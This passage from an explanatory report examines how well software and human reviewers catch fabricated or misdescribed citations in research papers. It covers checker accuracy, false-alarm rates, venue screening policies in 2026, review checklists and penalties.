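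How often the program's flags are correct depends heavily on what it checks. When Xu and colleagues ran it on references written by language models, it flagged about half. They checked 400 of those by hand, and 392 (98%) were invalid. In published papers, the program flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references, and only 739 (29%) were invalid. Another 1,301 were real papers, and 490 were websites, code or other non-academic sources. Published papers contain so few invalid references that even rare mistakes on valid ones produce most of the flags. This is why 16 people needed about a month to sort the flagged references, checking each at least twice.

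Xu and colleagues also checked a random sample of 400 references that the program had accepted, and found no invalid ones. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. At that upper limit, the program would have missed about 16,000 invalid references among the 2.2 million, more than 20 times the number found.

Because CiteVerifier compares only titles, it accepts a real title with invented authors. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a newer, stricter program that passes a reference only if the title, authors, web address and venue all match the record. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticizes earlier programs for giving only a yes-or-no verdict, with no category for unresolved evidence, and presents CiteTracer to address this.

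### Why most flags are false alarms

Let f be the share of sound references that a checker wrongly flags. With p for the share of faulty references and d for the detection rate, as before, the share of flags that are right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured d and f for 13 checkers on real and false references. They made most of the false ones by altering real entries. Twelve of the checkers were language models working from memory. They also tested a two-stage system, in which database software checks every reference first and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model that can look things up. The table applies four of the results to 10,000 references.

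| Checker | Detection rate | Sound references flagged | If 1 in 50 is faulty: faults found / false alarms | If 1 in 300 is faulty: faults found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 / 490 | 16 / 498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 183 / 1,578 | 31 / 1,605 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 / 6,880 | 30 / 6,997 |
| Two-stage system with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 198 / 363 | 33 / 369 |

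Kim and colleagues use 1 in 50 as a realistic rate of fabrication for a conference. That seems too high for individual references, since hand-checked audits in computing found that only 1–3% of papers contained any fabricated references. At 1 in 300, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimates for arXiv and PubMed Central, only 1 in 54 of Sonnet's flags would be right.

Even so, the software saves work. At two minutes per check, a person checking only the references Sonnet flags would find a fabricated one every 1.8 hours, compared with every ten hours without the flags. With the two-stage system, they would find one about every 24 minutes. But two minutes is optimistic for the flags that remain after a database search, because those are the hard ones to check. The two-stage result is also a best case, because the same team built the database software and the test.

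Giving a language model access to databases can increase false alarms. When GPT-5.1 was allowed up to five lookups, the share of false references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of sound references it flagged also rose, from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. False alarms were more common for recent papers, and GPT-5.1 working from memory wrongly flagged 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

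A journal also can't assume that a checker will keep performing as it did in a test. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% when the team repeated the test in September.

Looking only at papers with several flags would reduce the work. Sakai and colleagues' results show what this would have missed in language technology papers.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers to check by hand | Affected papers found, out of 295 |
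|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 2,950 | 295 |
| At least 2 | 694 | 172 |
| At least 3 | 168 | 96 |
| At least 4 | 77 | 59 |

A conference that checked only papers with three or more flags would do 6% of the work and find a third of the affected papers. This would be a reasonable way to look for the most careless authors, but it would miss too many fabricated references to keep them out of print.

### Who screens in 2026

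ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to Kim and colleagues. ACL, the main conference on language technology, used software to check the final versions of accepted papers and had senior members of its program committee confirm every flag. GPTZero announced that its software would check every reference in every EMNLP 2026 submission, and that senior committee members would examine the flags.

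*The Lancet* also screens submissions. Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity across its journals, told National Business Daily in July 2026 that its screening software flags duplicated content and references it cannot verify in databases. She said current tools can't always identify very realistic AI-generated references, so editors still have to look up anything suspicious.

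Topaz's audit in the same journal recommends building such checks into submission systems and applying them to papers already published. Practical Neurology notes that the audit measured how many of the references it flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

To judge whether a source supports a claim, software has to find the right passage and interpret it. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in stages. It picks the ten paragraphs of the source closest in meaning to the citing sentence, narrows them to three, and slides a three-sentence window over those. A small language model then estimates whether each window supports or contradicts the sentence. If its confidence is above 90%, the system stops there. Otherwise, a larger model reads the passages several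 times. If at least 60% of the readings agree, the system accepts their answer. If not, it leaves the question to a person.

BibAgent scored between 80% and 100% on 6,350 planted errors from 254 fields, depending on the language model it used. The same models scored 55% to 97% on their own when given the whole source. These scores are inflated because a system passed if any one of three attempts found the error and explained it correctly. The test also contained no correct citations, so it didn't measure how often BibAgent would flag a correct citation as wrong.

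Results on real citations are much weaker. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues had three experts label 1,444 citations from information science as accurate or as containing a minor or major error. Their system rewrites the citing sentence to keep only the part that the source is supposed to support, then looks for evidence. On 144 test citations, the best version scored 0.69 out of 1, with the three labels weighted equally so that the many accurate citations did not dominate the score. When the experts supplied the relevant passages, the best score was only 0.75. The models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better.

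The system costs about 1.2 US cents per citation, or about 50 cents for a paper that cites sources 40 times. He and colleagues recommend it for choosing which citations an expert should read.

BibAgent can also check a citation when it cannot open the source, by comparing the claim with what at least six later papers say about that source. With GPT-5, this method raised its score on the simpler errors to 80%, from 36% with web search. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce a misconception that many authors share. For example, suppose nobody could open the 1980 opioid letter, and the 608 articles that cited it all had equal weight. The 72% that used it as evidence that addiction was rare would each count as +1. If the rest were neutral, the average would be 0.72, far above BibAgent's threshold of 0.3 for calling a citation supported.

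A similar problem arises when one language model checks another's text. Suppose a model misdescribes 10 of 100 sources, and a checker misses a fifth of these errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, two errors remain. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind five of them, it misses those five and one of the others, so six remain. Neither team measured how often a checker shares the first model's misunderstandings. A checker from a different company may help, but much of its training text will be the same. It is safer to make the checker quote the source and use ordinary software to confirm that the quoted words appear there.

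### Making the check easier for people

The same rule would help human reviewers. If authors had to give the exact sentence and page that support each important claim, a reviewer could go straight to the passage instead of searching a 20-page article. If this shortened each check from ten minutes to one, a reviewer who still caught every error would find a major one about every 12 minutes instead of about every two hours, at the medical rate of 8 major errors per 100 citations.

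Warren and colleagues cite research suggesting that people engage more with evidence shown next to a claim than with links they have to follow. However, an excerpt can look convincing out of context, as it did to the physicians who gave up correct answers after reading one. An author can also quote a sentence that supports the claim and leave out the next sentence, which qualifies it. But software would easily catch invented quotations, such as those in *Noland*.

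The evidence for checklists is better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist called COBPeer with 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial. After short online training, each used the checklist on one real manuscript, with a suggested limit of 30 minutes. The team then compared their answers, and the journals' own reviews of the same manuscripts, with the judgment of experienced specialists.

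| | Novices with the checklist | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported items found | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items correctly left alone | 61% | 77% |
| Changes of main outcome found | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged outcomes correctly left alone | 77% | 98% |

Spotting a changed main outcome is the closest match to checking a source, because a reviewer has to open the trial's public registration and compare it with the manuscript. Few of the usual reviewers reported a change, while the novices, whose checklist included this comparison, found 61% of them. There were few such cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 77%.

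The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, who were writing a general assessment and may have noticed problems they did not mention. The checklist also produced more false alarms, though some of these may have been real but minor omissions, because the specialists counted only gaps that would hinder a later review of the evidence. Still, the difference is too large for these caveats to explain, and it suggests that reviewers overlook many things mainly because nobody asks about them. Asking reviewers on a form to open five named sources and copy out the supporting sentences would apply the same idea to citations.

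### Audits and planted test items

A journal could also audit a random sample of papers. If checking that every reference in a paper exists takes 80 minutes, auditing one paper in 20 would take four minutes per paper, averaged over all papers. The audit would directly catch only 5% of fabricated references, so it would be useful mainly for warning authors and measuring the problem. Checking 100 random citations would be enough to estimate roughly how often sources are misdescribed, since about eight major errors would be expected. Fabricated references are rarer and would need a larger sample. If 2% of papers have one, an audit of 100 papers has a 13% chance of finding none.

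An editor could counter the prevalence effect by adding false references to some manuscripts and seeing whether the reviewers report them. To raise the rate of false references from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50, the editor would have to plant about five per 300 references, or two for every three papers with 40 references each. Nobody knows whether this would help with reviewers who rarely open sources.

The editor could also use the planted items to estimate each reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who reported 12 of 40 would have a catch rate of about 30%, give or take 14 percentage points. The editor would need a reliable way to remove the items afterwards, or they could end up in print, as Elsevier's invented formatting example did.

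### One name for each source

Most researchers already hold authors responsible for their references, but a paper may have ten authors who each assume that another one checked. A journal could instead ask for the initials of the person who opened each source and the date they opened it. This would take almost no time if that person filled it in while reading.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The bystander experiment suggests that people are more likely to act when the job is clearly theirs, but LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* without looking up its cases. Initials are therefore more useful next to a quotation or page number, which someone else can check. People should also initial the final list, since a chatbot may add a reference after the last check.

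### What penalties have achieved

Conferences and preprint servers now severely penalize fabricated references. ICLR treats them as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them without further review. EMNLP may do the same, and GPTZero says all authors involved may be ineligible to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

arXiv can ban authors for a year. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once they have been accepted elsewhere, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

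Others are less sure what a fair penalty is. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says the NeurIPS board's statement suggests the board did not know what to do about the 53 affected papers. Kleinert says *The Lancet* will reject a paper over inappropriate invented references even after accepting it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate than a retraction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. For published papers, Topaz's view fits the evidence better, because many of these errors seem careless and the research may be sound.

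There is little sign so far that penalties change behaviour. Reviewers for ACL 2026 found many non-existent references, and the organizers rejected those submissions. Authors could still correct their references in the final versions of accepted papers, but the organizers found more than 100 of these that cited non-existent works, and rejected them too. The threat of rejection therefore did not reach or persuade everyone, though we can't tell from this how many authors it made more careful. The number of known court cases has fallen during 2026, but Charlotin attributes this mainly to better AI tools.

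A penalty deters little if few people are caught. Suppose authors who don't check leave a fabricated reference in 2% of their papers. Skipping an 80-minute check would carry a 1% risk of a one-year ban if arXiv found half of these papers, but only a 0.1% risk if it found one in 20, and many authors would take that smaller risk. Better screening makes the same penalty more effective, provided a person confirms each flag before anyone is punished.

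Under certification rules, people must promise that they have checked. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of Texas also required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against law reports or a traditional legal database. Xu and colleagues propose that conferences ask authors for a similar statement about their citations. Such a promise is easy to make, so its value depends on whether anyone tests it.

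Nearly all these penalties are for citing works that do not exist. Authors can avoid them by running their reference list through a checker, without opening any of the sources. If the rules succeed, fabricated references will become rarer, but misdescribed sources, which are far more common, may not.

### What to leave to software

Software can now do the first check of whether cited works exist. Unlike people, it looks up every reference, so a person needs to review only the ones it flags. Most flags on published papers are wrong, so that person should ask the author about a flagged reference rather than assume the work doesn't exist.

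Software can also do most of the detail checking. Once it has found the right work, it can compare each field of the reference with the publisher's record and propose a correction, which an author can accept or refuse in seconds. Matching the record to the reference still needs care when the reference gives the title of one paper and the identifier of another.

No software can tell whether the authors have read a source. A journal can ask for a quotation and a page number, but these show only that a person or an AI tool found the passage.

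A person still has to read the source to judge whether it supports the claim. Software can rank citations by risk for about 50 cents a paper, but it is not accurate enough on real citations to decide whether any one of them is sound. A sensible arrangement would be for a named reviewer to open the sources behind the paper's main conclusions first, whether or not the software flags them, and then the other flagged sources. At ten minutes each, five sources would take 50 minutes.
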